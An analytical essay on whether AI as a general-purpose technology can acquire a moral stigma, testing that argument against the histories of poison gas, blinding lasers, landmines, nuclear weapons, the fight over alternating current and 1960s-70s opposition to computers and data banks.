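# Whether Stigma Can Attach to a General-Purpose Technology

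## The argument and the terms it uses

Stigma is shared moral disapproval that marks a thing, an act or a person as disgraceful and lowers the standing of whoever has to do with it. Some weapons carry a stigma. Most governments denounce poison gas, the few that have used it in recent decades are mostly pariahs, and states banned blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them. Electricity, computing and aviation carry none, though armies have killed enormous numbers of people with the help of all three. Many writers put artificial intelligence (AI) on the side of electricity and infer that it cannot become shameful either. The inference matters to anyone who hopes that AI might one day face the kind of restraint that gas does. Set out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

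1. Stigma needs an object that people can pick out and condemn as a whole.
2. A general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use for almost everything, offers no such object.
3. Nobody condemns what civilians and armies depend on.
4. Therefore lasting restraint on AI must target narrow uses.

No author states the argument in exactly these four lines, and the closest versions come from work on arms control, where stigma is only one consideration among several. The fullest is *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, by the military technology analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022), which classes AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than with discrete weapons such as the submarine or the blinding laser. The paper argues that the difference matters because armies keep to a limit in wartime when every side can see where it lies. Any soldier understands "no gas",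 but "no AI" is less clear because people disagree about what counts as AI. Much of what armies want from AI is also mundane, such as predicting when an engine will need repair, so a pledge to do without it would resemble a late nineteenth-century pledge to do without industry. The paper therefore sets aside a general ban and looks for particular military applications that states might agree to limit. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) links clarity directly to stigma, arguing that a simple ban helps adversaries coordinate and also helps stigmatize the weapon.

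Others make the same comparison more briefly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), called AI "the ultimate enabler" and cited the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had likened it to electricity. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares AI to computers and the combustion engine.

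Premise 3 is harder to attribute to anyone. Scharre and Lamberth come close when they observe that states find it easier to renounce a new weapon than one they already depend on for their security. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) says more bluntly that chemical and biological weapons face powerful taboos, whereas leading the development of AI "confers prestige rather than stigma". That describes how things stood in 2025 and leaves open whether they could change.

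The conclusion follows from the premises only if lasting restraint needs stigma, which none of the premises asserts and which Scharre and Lamberth do not believe. On their reading of the record, fear of reprisal holds armies back in the heat of war, and international opprobrium does not. Somebody could therefore accept all three premises and still hope to restrain AI broadly, for instance by controlling the specialised chips on which it runs. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Scharre and Lamberth's finding that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others, such as the limits on aerial bombing and submarine warfare. A total ban on one narrow application of AI might avoid this problem, but a rule about when and where an army may use that application probably would not.

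### Stigma and what resembles it

The Greeks used the word "stigma" for signs cut or burned into the body of a slave, a criminal or a traitor. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), gave it its modern technical sense of an attribute "that is deeply discrediting". He added that whether an attribute is discrediting depends on what others expect of the person who has it, so the same attribute can disgrace one person and be ordinary in another. A middle-class boy doesn't mind being seen on his way to the library, but Goffman quotes a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before going in. Goffman also observed that stigma spreads to people close to the stigmatized person, weakening at each step. A hangman's family shares some of his discredit, and their friends may share a little of theirs.

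All this concerns people. A rifle has no reputation to lose and cannot feel ashamed, so "stigmatized weapon" has to be shorthand for a weapon that discredits whoever uses, owns or makes it. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen 2014) applies the concept to states. Following the sociologists Link and Phelan, it describes four steps: people label a difference, they link the label to a stereotype, they separate "us" from "them", and the labelled party loses status and suffers discrimination. A label alone is not enough. A poor rank on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt they seem, can affect the aid a country receives, but Adler-Nissen reserves the word "stigma" for cases that lead to loss of standing. Some states reject the judgment, and she gives Cuba as an example of one that turned it back on its accusers. If a technology carried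 a stigma in this sense, we would expect particular parties to suffer for it, for example by losing partners or being excluded from respectable company.

Allison (2023), in *Stigma*, thinks that stigma does not require most people to sincerely disapprove, and he criticises Goffman for suggesting that it does. For example, a community might have a norm that men should beat their wives. Most of the men privately think the norm is bad and ignore it at home, but each joins in deriding any man who openly defies it, for fear of being derided himself. The defiant man bears a stigma that hardly anyone believes he deserves. Conversely, if many people think badly of someone but nobody expresses it, that person has nothing to be ashamed of in public. On Allison's account, a community stigmatizes someone when its members shame that person because they believe the person has departed from a social norm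 or standard.

Stigma is different from unpopularity. Commuters may hate a railway that always runs late without being embarrassed to ride it, and a poll in which most people say they dislike AI would show only that they dislike it. Stigma also differs from fear of risk, because it adds the idea that the thing is tainted. People keep well away from a high-voltage line but don't think less of the engineer who repairs it.

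A taboo is stronger than a stigma. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Tannenwald (2005) describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition concerned with danger, covering what people simply do not do, say or touch. Her example is the first use of nuclear weapons, which leaders in the 1950s discussed as a practical option and which has since become close to unthinkable. She calls this a "bright line" norm because everyone would know at once if somebody crossed it. Stigma can exist without any of this, as it does for the many smokers who are ashamed of smoking but still smoke.

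A legal prohibition is a ban set by law or treaty, and it need not bring disgrace. The Hague Convention of 1899 banned the use in war of expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body. Police forces now use them widely, as do civilians for self-defence, partly because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. Disgrace can also occur without a ban, as it did for the hangman, whose trade was lawful.

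### General-purpose and dual-use technologies

The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave general-purpose technology its usual definition in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995), with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as their examples. Such a technology serves as an input to many other industries, has room to keep improving, and prompts further inventions, because each improvement makes research more productive in the industries that use it. A better electric motor, for example, makes more kinds of machine worth designing. *AI and the Economy* (2026) and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) apply this test to AI and find that it meets all three conditions. Writers on security prefer the phrase "enabling technology", which means the same thing in this report.

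The definition does not cover morality or whether people can draw a line around the technology. Premise 2 is therefore a further claim about general-purpose technologies that does not follow from the definition. It has some intuitive force because wide use is the first mark of such a technology, so anyone who condemned electricity would have to condemn lamps, lifts and dialysis machines along with the electric chair. The boundary of the category is also not sharp. The CNAS report classes aircraft with missiles as a "discrete technology", although aviation now serves trade, tourism, medicine and war.

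Dual use means having both civilian and military applications. In Horowitz's example, the algorithms that tag holiday photographs and those that Project Maven, an American military programme, set out to apply to drone footage perform the same underlying task of quickly identifying and labelling what is in an image. A technology can be dual use without being general-purpose. Chlorine, for example, has been used to disinfect water and to gas trenches, but it does not drive growth across the whole economy. In the argument, breadth of use is supposed to make the target of stigma less clear, while civilian use is supposed to give a large public a reason to defend the technology.

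### What people condemn when they condemn a technology

A doctor who restarts a heart with a defibrillator and a torturer who wires a prisoner to a generator both pass an electric current through a human body. Most people would say that electricity plainly carries no stigma, and that hardly anything is more disgraceful than what the torturer did. Both answers are right, because the first is about a technology and the second is about an act. A question about stigma can be about at least five different kinds of object, including these two.

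The disapproval may fall on a device. Many people find some electrical devices vile in themselves, such as a shock belt that a guard triggers by remote control, but not a defibrillator. It may fall on a technique, such as passing current through the body, which can attract suspicion even when doctors use it. Many patients still dread electroconvulsive therapy, which psychiatrists use against severe depression. Disapproval may also fall on a use, such as forcing a confession by pain, or on an activity that comes before any use, such as manufacturing shock belts for export. Or it may fall on people, such as the torturer, the firm that sold the equipment or, if Goffman is right about the hangman, the torturer's children.

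In practice, people argue over which of these objects is the proper one. Tannenwald describes two moral views of nuclear weapons that competed politically for years. The traditional military view was that technology is neutral and only how an army uses it matters. The rival view was that any use is wrong, so the weapon itself is out of bounds. The rival view eventually prevailed.

In AI, there are possible objects of stigma at each level. People could object to a particular product, to the technique of cloning a voice from a recording, or to the use of cameras to identify strangers in the street by their faces. They could object to those who rely on AI, and *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants behaved as if taking AI's advice carried a stigma. People could also object to building ever more capable systems, whatever anyone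 later does with them. This activity is narrower than AI as a whole, but it is not a use of AI. The argument leaves it out by concluding that only uses remain to be condemned if people cannot condemn the whole technology.

### Evidence that would tell against the premises

One good example of a stigma that took hold while its object was still unclear would refute Premise 1, that a stigma needs a clear object, but not the milder claim that a clear object helps. Tannenwald's account gives some reason to expect such cases. She argues that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, then defend it as engineers built smaller bombs that blurred it. If that happens often, a clear object is sometimes a result of the stigma rather than a condition for it, so each case depends on which came first.

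The most direct evidence against premise 2 would be a society that came to treat a whole general-purpose technology as disgraceful. Condemnation of a bounded part of such a technology, such as a type of machine or a branch of research, would also count against the premise if it went beyond any one application. Objections to a single application do not count, since the argument allows for those. Surveys that record dislike do not count either.

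A counterexample to premise 3 would be something that people depended on heavily and still came to condemn. Dependence has to be judged by how much work relied on the thing before people condemned it, and by what substitutes would have cost then. Otherwise, a defender of the premise could always reply that if people gave the thing up, they never really depended on it, and no evidence could count against the premise. People must have relied on the thing before condemning it, but they need not have stopped using it, because premise 3 is about what people condemn, not what they abandon. Condemnation by people who still use the thing would therefore refute the premise, though it might not restrain anyone.

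## What made some weapons stigmatizable

Premise 1, that stigma needs an object people can identify and condemn as a whole, is plausible mainly because of the example of weapons. Political scientists who study norms have long asked why a few weapons became disgraceful while others that killed far more people did not. They point to the kind of harm a weapon does, how clearly it can be distinguished from other weapons, its resemblance to something already forbidden, and the people who campaigned against it. Lawyers and defence analysts who have studied the same cases mostly argue instead that states renounce the weapons they can do without.

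### Harm, boundaries, precedents and campaigners

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns that cross national borders, such as those against torture, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink concluded that such campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and when a short, clear causal chain links the harm to somebody responsible. The chain matters because people need to know whom to blame, as they do when a torturer injures a prisoner. Activists also persuaded many people to blame the World Bank for harm from projects it funded, but they had less success blaming the International Monetary Fund for food riots, because government decisions and several economic steps lie between the loan and the riot.

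Gas fits this condition well, since somebody releases it and the people downwind choke. Landmines were harder to stigmatize. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) recounts that armies had long regarded them as ordinary and indispensable defensive weapons. In the 1990s campaigners published casualty data from field hospitals alongside photographs of people who had lost limbs. The victim of a mine may step on it years after the war and never learn who laid it, so the campaign blamed any government that made, sold or used mines.

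With a bright line, in Tannenwald's sense, a government has no small first step that it can defend as harmless. The economist Thomas Schelling made a related point about gas, which Scharre and Lamberth discuss. Enemies would have to agree on how much gas, where and against whom to limit themselves to "some gas", but they can settle on "no gas" without communicating. Schelling was explaining how enemies coordinate, though, which they could do without anyone feeling ashamed.

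The line around nuclear weapons was not obvious at first. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki continued a campaign of firebombing against nearly every important Japanese city, and that the heaviest conventional raids of the war came afterwards. On their account, a stigma emerged only with thermonuclear weapons, which seemed out of proportion to any military purpose, and then spread to all nuclear weapons, however small. This is not quite a counterexample to Premise 1, although people condemned something before they had agreed on its boundaries. Critics of the hydrogen bomb had a definite thing to object to, and when they widened the objection, they could stop at a physical difference, the nuclear reaction, which was one of only a few places where they could have drawn the line.

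Treaty drafters can also make a ban look clearer than it is. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions obliges its members never to use these weapons, which scatter smaller bombs called submunitions, under any circumstances. Its definition then exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Scharre and Lamberth infer that the drafters wanted the stigmatizing force of a total ban and so put the exceptions in the definition. If they are right, it may be enough for stigma that people believe the banned weapon is clearly defined.

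An older prohibition helps campaigners because they don't have to win the whole argument afresh. Scholars use the term "grafting" for tying a new norm to an accepted one to win support for it. For gas, the obvious precedent was poison, which the Hindu Laws of Manu forbade in battle some two thousand years ago. The political scientist Richard Price, whose *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) is the best-known history of the subject, attributes the taboo partly to the old horror of poison. The law professor Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, quotes a First World War veteran who found gas "mean and treacherous", much as people had always spoken of poisoners. But the link between gas and poison was not automatic. The Hague conference of 1899 dealt with them in separate rules, and when Germany released chlorine in 1915 it argued that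 gas was no crueller than blowing men to bits with artillery.

Price and Tannenwald put more weight on a precedent that hardly anyone took seriously at the time. The delegates of 1899 agreed to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gas largely because no such weapon existed and they seemed to be giving up nothing. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban anyway, and the other delegates accepted it because it seemed only to restate the old one. That treaty never took effect, but its clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which did. Public alarm also helped. Much of it came from the chemical industry, which had exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs, and from the gas warfare services, which had done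 so to avoid being disbanded. Gas was always easy to distinguish from other weapons, but luck and Hughes had a good deal to do with governments condemning it as a whole instead of restricting it as they restricted explosives.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) argues that campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade governments one by one. Once about a third of states accept the norm, the rest follow quickly, less because the arguments have convinced them than because they want to be respected and to avoid the shame of holding out. The landmine campaign went roughly this way. Campaigners published lists of the governments that objected to a ban, and Finnemore and Sikkink date the tipping point to May 1997, when about sixty states supported one. More than 120 signed the Mine Ban Treaty that December.

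Shame of this kind can wear off. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, all openly citing national security. By contrast, Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran in the 1980s, and both sides in Syria denied using it, which Price (2013) thought had the odd effect of reinforcing the taboo. A government that will defend a weapon in public can't find it very shameful, so by this test the stigma on gas is much stronger than the stigma on mines.

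### Accounts that begin with usefulness

Watts searched the history of weapons law for traits that make a weapon tolerant of regulation or resistant to it, and he settled on six. He puts effectiveness first, meaning that a weapon reaches enemies whom little else can reach, or that it can win a war. Novelty has a mixed record, since states accepted early limits on gas but resisted them on submarines. A weapon is harder to ban if it is widely deployed or medically compatible, meaning that field hospitals already know how to treat its wounds. Powerful states often try to suppress a disruptive weapon, as the medieval popes did with the crossbow, but they rarely succeed. Notoriety, the bad name that campaigns and public disgust can give a weapon, is the only trait of the six that resembles stigma.

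Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, asked the narrower question of when outright bans succeed, and Scharre and Lamberth summarise her eight factors. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, and less likely to if the weapon has proved useful or is the only way to achieve some goal. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if an earlier rule already covers the weapon, if advocacy groups and the public care about the issue, and if many states join, including the ones that matter. Crootof considers public opinion "far from decisive".

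Scharre and Lamberth reduce the relevant factors to desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, and military value matters more. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear limit, keep to it and verify that others are complying, and on how many states have to take part. Restraint is most likely when both are high. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but nuclear states have kept them because no other weapon does what they do.

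Incendiary weapons are good evidence for this camp. They burn their victims, and the public saw photographs of burned Vietnamese children. Ancient texts forbade fire-tipped weapons alongside poisoned ones, and campaigners pushed hard for a ban. Every feature that norms scholars look for was present, yet the protocol that states agreed in 1980 only restricts the use of incendiaries near civilians and does not protect soldiers. Watts's explanation is that fire can reach soldiers in trenches and bunkers. Napalm still has a terrible reputation, however, so its usefulness prevented a ban but not the stigma.

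Nuclear weapons also fit this pattern. They are among the most useful weapons, yet their first use is probably more taboo than the use of gas. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge this as a rare exception, in which norms have helped restrain states even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind, though they add that the taboo may be weakening. These accounts were designed to explain which weapons states agree to give up, and they do that fairly well, but they do much less to explain which weapons become shameful to use.

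### The ban on blinding lasers

By the 1990s lasers were reading compact discs, carrying telephone calls and cutting tissue in surgery. Armies used them to measure distances, guide munitions, communicate and simulate combat in training. Condemning lasers as such would have met much the same difficulty as condemning AI does now, and the campaigners did not try.

A ban on lasers that blind people first came up in the 1970s, at a conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Delegates discussed the lasers under the heading of future weapons, and napalm, which was already in use, seemed more urgent. Sweden then proposed a ban in the negotiations for the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Other states rejected it. Some doubted that blinding a soldier caused unnecessary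 suffering, and some feared that the ban would extend to lasers that armies relied on.

Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, this time treating blinding lasers as a separate issue. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts. Supporters of a ban had to answer the objection that most people would rather be blind than dead. They replied that the injury was incurable, that no prosthesis could help, and that people dread blindness more than almost any other wound. It also helped that everyone could picture being blind, even though the weapon was new. Human Rights Watch took up the cause, and France and Sweden pressed for a conference to review the 1980 convention.

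The United States had at least ten laser weapon systems in development by 1995, according to Human Rights Watch, but it went from opposing the ban to being a leading supporter. Countries still disagreed about what to ban. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind, so that a soldier whose range-finder accidentally hit someone's eye would not be breaking the law. The American version prevailed in a closed meeting, and the conference adopted the protocol in October 1995. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether or not they have other combat functions. Range-finders and target designators stayed lawful, as did "dazzlers", which blind only momentarily.

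States thus condemned one application of a versatile technology entirely, while the technology itself remained acceptable. They defined that application by its purpose rather than by technical features such as power or wavelength. Scharre and Lamberth think bans on emerging weapons last longer when drafted this way, because nobody can foresee how the engineering will develop. This suggests that the object Premise 1 requires can be quite a small part of a technology.

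It is harder to say how much stigma contributed to the ban on blinding lasers. The ICRC relied on expert advice and did not openly shame governments, and Rosert and Sauer describe the campaign as less concerted than the one against mines. No army has fielded the weapon, so none has faced disgrace for using it. Watts also offers a practical explanation for the ban. A laser needs a clear line of sight, as a rifle does, and reaches nobody whom other weapons cannot reach. Dazzlers also gave armies much of the same battlefield effect. The case is strong evidence that states can ban one application of a widely used technology before they come to depend on it, but weaker evidence that they considered that application shameful.

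### Whether gas is shameful or merely useless

The argument that gas is not much use starts from the First World War. The two sides fired some 66 million gas shells, but gas killed only about 90,000 people, less than one per cent of the war's dead. Masks protected soldiers, and at Loos in 1915 the wind blew British chlorine back into the British trenches. Scharre and Lamberth argue that by the Second World War every major power had a stockpile and knew that using it would mainly bring retaliation in kind. Britain planned to stop German invaders on the beaches with explosives, not gas. The exceptions fit this account, since Japan used gas against China and Bashar al-Assad used it in Syria, and in both cases the victims had no gas to retaliate with. Watts suspects that the ban on gas may reflect its ineffectiveness as much as the suffering it causes.

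Price and Tannenwald deny that this can be the whole explanation. Soldiers have never agreed that gas is useless, and military establishments have often judged it favourably. Price and Tannenwald's best example is the war in the Pacific. Gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops holding out in caves and tunnels, and they say the United States had no retaliation to fear, yet it did not use gas. Price and Tannenwald also ask why fear of retaliation would have been so effective at preventing gas attacks when it did not stop either side from firebombing cities. Historians often add that armies in the Second World War were unprepared for chemical warfare, but they reply that this was largely because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

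This reply is central to the dispute. If armies neglect a weapon because it is disreputable, they will never learn to use it well, and its poor record will then look like the reason for its bad name. The low military value of gas would be partly an effect of the stigma. Scharre and Lamberth themselves concede that making the enemy fight in masks is worth a good deal, and that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted.

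Ineffectiveness also cannot explain why a weapon becomes stigmatized. Armies have abandoned many weapons that worked poorly, such as the musket, without coming to see them as shameful. Price (2013) remarked in *The World's Red Line* that when gas killed civilians in Syria in 2013, it provoked a reaction that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. But stigma alone cannot explain the timing. The Hague declaration was already in force in 1915, and it gave way within months once generals thought that gas might break the stalemate. The most likely explanation combines the two. Because gas had only modest military value, armies gave up little by not using it in the 1940s, and that restraint then reinforced itself. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argued that the longer gas went unused, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it, while they got used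 to pictures of air raids.

### Gas, lasers and AI against the criteria

The table below merges the overlapping criteria from these accounts and applies them to poison gas, blinding lasers and AI. "AI" here means the whole field, as in Premise 2.

| Criterion | Poison gas | Blinding lasers | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible bodily harm, short causal chain | Yes | Yes, though only foreseen | Fails |
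| Bright line | Yes, "no gas" | Yes, designed to blind | Fails |
| Older prohibition to build on | Yes, poison | Yes, unnecessary suffering | Unclear |
| Campaigners and notoriety | Strong | Modest | Unclear |
| Low military value | Disputed | Probably | Fails |
| Not yet widely deployed | True in 1899 | True in 1995 | Fails |
| Wounds that doctors struggle to treat | Partly | Yes | Does not apply |
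| Indiscriminate effects | Often | No | Unclear |
| Disruptive to the existing order | Somewhat | No | Yes, but this rarely helps |
| Compliance that others can check | With inspections | Untested | Unclear |
| Few states need to agree | No | No | Fails |

AI fails the test of harm because it causes no distinctive injury. Someone killed by an AI-guided drone dies of an ordinary explosion, and the blame has to pass through a commander, an operator, a manufacturer and whoever trained the model. Even autonomous weapons have this problem because, as Rosert and Sauer argue, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. AI also fails the bright-line test because people disagree about what counts as AI. Its military value and deployment become greater obstacles to stigma every year. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) judged states unlikely to accept a specific ban on such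 weapons soon, chiefly because nobody yet knew how effective they would be. Ten years later, the Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic cited Israel's use of AI decision-support systems in Gaza. AI fails the test of numbers too, but this matters less because gas and blinding lasers also failed it.

Several of the unclear entries could be resolved either way. Campaigners have looked for an older rule to base their objections to autonomous weapons on, and the closest is a customary principle that people must be able to control the weapons they use. Rosert and Sauer consider it weaker than the written rules that helped to ban mines and blinding lasers, and they would rather appeal to human dignity. They consider indiscriminateness a poor basis for objection because better software might one day distinguish civilians from soldiers as well as people do. Compliance is hard to check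 with software, but Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could inspect one another's systems or restrict the computing hardware. Notoriety can change quickly and depends more on campaigners than on the technology.

The comparison is also a little unfair to AI because it sets a whole field beside single products of other fields. Gas is one product of chemistry, and the blinding laser is one product of optics. If the last column were "chemistry," it would fail most of the same tests, because chemistry causes no characteristic injury and has no clear boundary, and every army depends on it, yet gas was still stigmatized. AI's poor results therefore apply to the field as a whole, and something narrower within it might do better.

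The argument's conclusion depends on the assumption that this smaller thing would have to be a use, but neither of the two weapons quite fits. A blinding laser is a type of device, and the 1995 protocol forbids its transfer as well as its use. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 identifies a chemical weapon by the purpose for which somebody holds the chemical, and it forbids its members to make or store gas even if they never release any.

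## Electricity and computing

Electricity and computing are the natural evidence for Premise 2, that a general-purpose technology has nothing for stigma to attach to, because hardly anyone is ashamed of owning a light switch or a laptop. But both technologies had determined opponents in their early decades. What those opponents attacked and why they failed matter as much to the premise as the fact that they failed.

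### The campaign against alternating current

Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. That voltage was fairly safe, but carrying power much beyond a mile required very thick, expensive copper wires. From 1886 George Westinghouse sold a rival system that used alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it near the customer, so thin wires could serve a whole town from one station. Edison's side was losing market share and, according to National Geographic's *Edison and Tesla* (2016), responded with sensational newspaper stories about the dangers of alternating current.

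High-voltage lines for street lamps hung in a tangle over Manhattan, and in the spring of 1888 several people died after touching them. That June an engineer named Harold P. Brown blamed alternating current itself and asked the city to limit it to 300 volts, which would have made it nearly useless for transmission. Edison lent him laboratory space and an assistant. At Columbia College in July, Brown shocked a caged dog with up to 1,000 volts of direct current, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had weakened the dog, so four days later he killed three more with alternating current alone.

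New York had just replaced hanging with electrocution, and the law did not specify which current to use. In December Brown killed several calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory in front of the doctors and lawyers advising the state, and they recommended alternating current. Westinghouse refused to sell generators for executions (Scientific American, *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry*), but Brown obtained three of his machines through another competitor, Thomson-Houston. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) calls the affair "a macabre chapter in the history of marketing tactics". Edison's allies could now tell the public that Westinghouse wanted to wire their homes with the current the state used on murderers. Brown's circular letter put the phrase "executioner's current" in bold type, and some people proposed "Westinghoused" as the word for dying in the chair.

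The electric chair was supposed to disgrace whoever sold the current, much as Goffman thought a hangman's trade discredited his family, whereas a safety warning only gives people a reason to keep away from a wire. The companies evidently thought the tactic might work. Thomson-Houston sold alternating-current equipment too, and its president did not want his own machines in the prison.

On 11 October 1889 a telegraph lineman died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd, and his body hung there burning for most of an hour. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) describes how, three days later, much of Manhattan was dark because the mayor had ordered the companies to shut off their high-voltage arc lights. For a while the hostility spread well beyond alternating current. One press cable from New York reported that high and low currents now seemed equally dangerous and that the idea of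 electric street lighting had become obnoxious.

Edison (1889) then joined in under his own name with *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*. He wrote that he would like to "prohibit entirely" the use of alternating current, which he said companies adopted only to save money on copper and land. He did not think burying the wires would help, and compared it to putting a nitroglycerine factory underground to make it safe. Yet he asked the authorities only to cap the voltage and to send inspectors, as they already did for steam boilers. The president of the city's Board of Health had come to much the same view by mid-October, according to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*.

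The attempt to outlaw alternating current failed for several reasons. Without the savings from alternating current, which Edison put down to greed, many small towns could not have had electric light. When he went to Virginia in February 1890 to support a bill against high voltages, opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen towns there with electricity used his system. Brown's evidence was also poor. He blamed alternating current for thirty deaths, but Westinghouse's investigators, who were not neutral, could find only one that it might have caused. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* published letters from Brown's desk that exposed his dealings with the Edison company, and a popular speaker called him "a lizard-blooded scientific promoter of murder". The October panic did much to restore Brown's reputation, but by then Edison was losing control of his own firm, which merged with Thomson-Houston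 in 1892 to form General Electric and sold alternating current itself. Hughes notes that by 1917 alternating current accounted for more than 95 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States.

Meanwhile inspectors had become responsible for the worst hazards. The city cut down overhead wires in the winter of 1889–90. A law to bury them had already passed by March 1888, according to a history of that month's blizzard by CUNY, the city's public university. In 1897 engineers, insurers and architects agreed on the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, which sorts its rules for indoor wiring largely by voltage, with separate rules below 300 volts, from 300 to 3,000, and above that. It requires electricians to treat every wire as bare, however well insulated, and bans no type of current. The drafters sent the text to 1,200 people for comment, according to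 the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, and one participant warned that strict standards would "stagnate the whole business". Later drafters have revised the code on a three-year cycle, as IEEE's *National electric code* explains.

Alternating current was part of a general-purpose technology, and engineers could easily tell it from direct current. Edison condemned it for every purpose, including lamps and motors. So Premise 2 is false if it means that people can condemn only the applications of such a technology. It is harder to say how much of the public's hostility was stigma and how much was fear. The companies worried about disgrace, but there is little sign that anyone looked down on Westinghouse's customers. Premise 3 does not explain the outcome very well either. Few people depended on alternating current in 1889, and New York could still go back to gas lamps. The benefits people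 expected from it mattered more than dependence, as did the discovery that better wiring removed most of the danger.

### Electricity in war

Electricity came to serve armies everywhere without acquiring the reputation Brown had tried to give it. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) traces how its military use spread. The French used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris. Navies wired their guns so that one officer could fire them all together, as about half the British battle fleet could by 1914. Russian operators jammed Japanese radio in 1904, and in the First World War the British tracked German submarines by their signals. Electric motors also let factories turn out far more weapons. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies typically change war this way, through many separate improvements spread over decades.

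Some contemporaries expected electricity to produce devastating weapons. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that would kill whole armies at the flip of a switch, and a magazine writer predicted in 1911 that waves of electricity would consume everything for hundreds of miles by 1950. No such weapon appeared. When the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt in the 1930s about a rumoured German death ray, he dismissed it and turned to detecting aircraft by radio, the principle of radar.

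Campaigners could have targeted a working death ray as easily as they targeted gas. Instead, electricity was used in firing shells and torpedoes, and people blamed those weapons. Submarines ran on electric batteries under water, yet the governments that tried to restrain submarine warfare did not restrict batteries. These examples support Premise 2 better than anything in the quarrel between Edison and Westinghouse. The same pattern may hold for AI, since Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more to armies in intelligence, logistics and communications than in weapons. They warn, though, that autonomy sets some AI systems apart from anything electrical.

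### Data banks and campus computers

In the 1960s most Americans encountered computers through punched cards, which came with bills or registration forms and carried an instruction not to fold, spindle or mutilate them. Some student protesters at Berkeley wore that instruction in 1964 because they resented a university that seemed to treat its cards more carefully than its people.

In 1965 a committee of social scientists under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a Federal Data Center to improve statistics by bringing together records that government agencies kept on scattered tapes and cards. Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey congressman, feared it could become a dossier on every citizen, and at hearings in July 1966 he warned of a "computerized man" stripped of his privacy. Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer and pioneer of computer networks who testified at the hearings, thought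 that linking many separate computers would pose the same danger without a central data bank. In 1968 a House committee advised against a national data bank until there was a way to protect privacy. The agencies kept their computers after the plan died.

Opponents of the Vietnam War targeted computers more directly. In 1970 students at the University of Illinois protested against ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer that their university was designing with Defense Department money, and the machine ended up at a NASA centre in California. That August four men bombed the building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center at the University of Wisconsin, killing Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had no part in the Army's work. In February 1971 protesters occupied Stanford's computation centre to stop a program that simulated an amphibious landing. They wanted to get the military off the computers,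 and few of them asked their universities to give computers up.

The dispute over data banks ended in regulation. After a former Army officer revealed that the Army was keeping files on civilians' politics, Senator Sam Ervin held hearings on federal data banks in 1971. In 1973 a government committee led by Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist, recommended that nobody keep secret files on people, that people be able to see and correct their records, and that information collected for one purpose not be used for another without consent. Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies. With some exceptions, agencies may not record how citizens exercise their right to free speech. They also need a person's written consent to share that person's record unless a listed exemption applies. The exemption for any "routine use" that an agency has announced has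 proved very broad.

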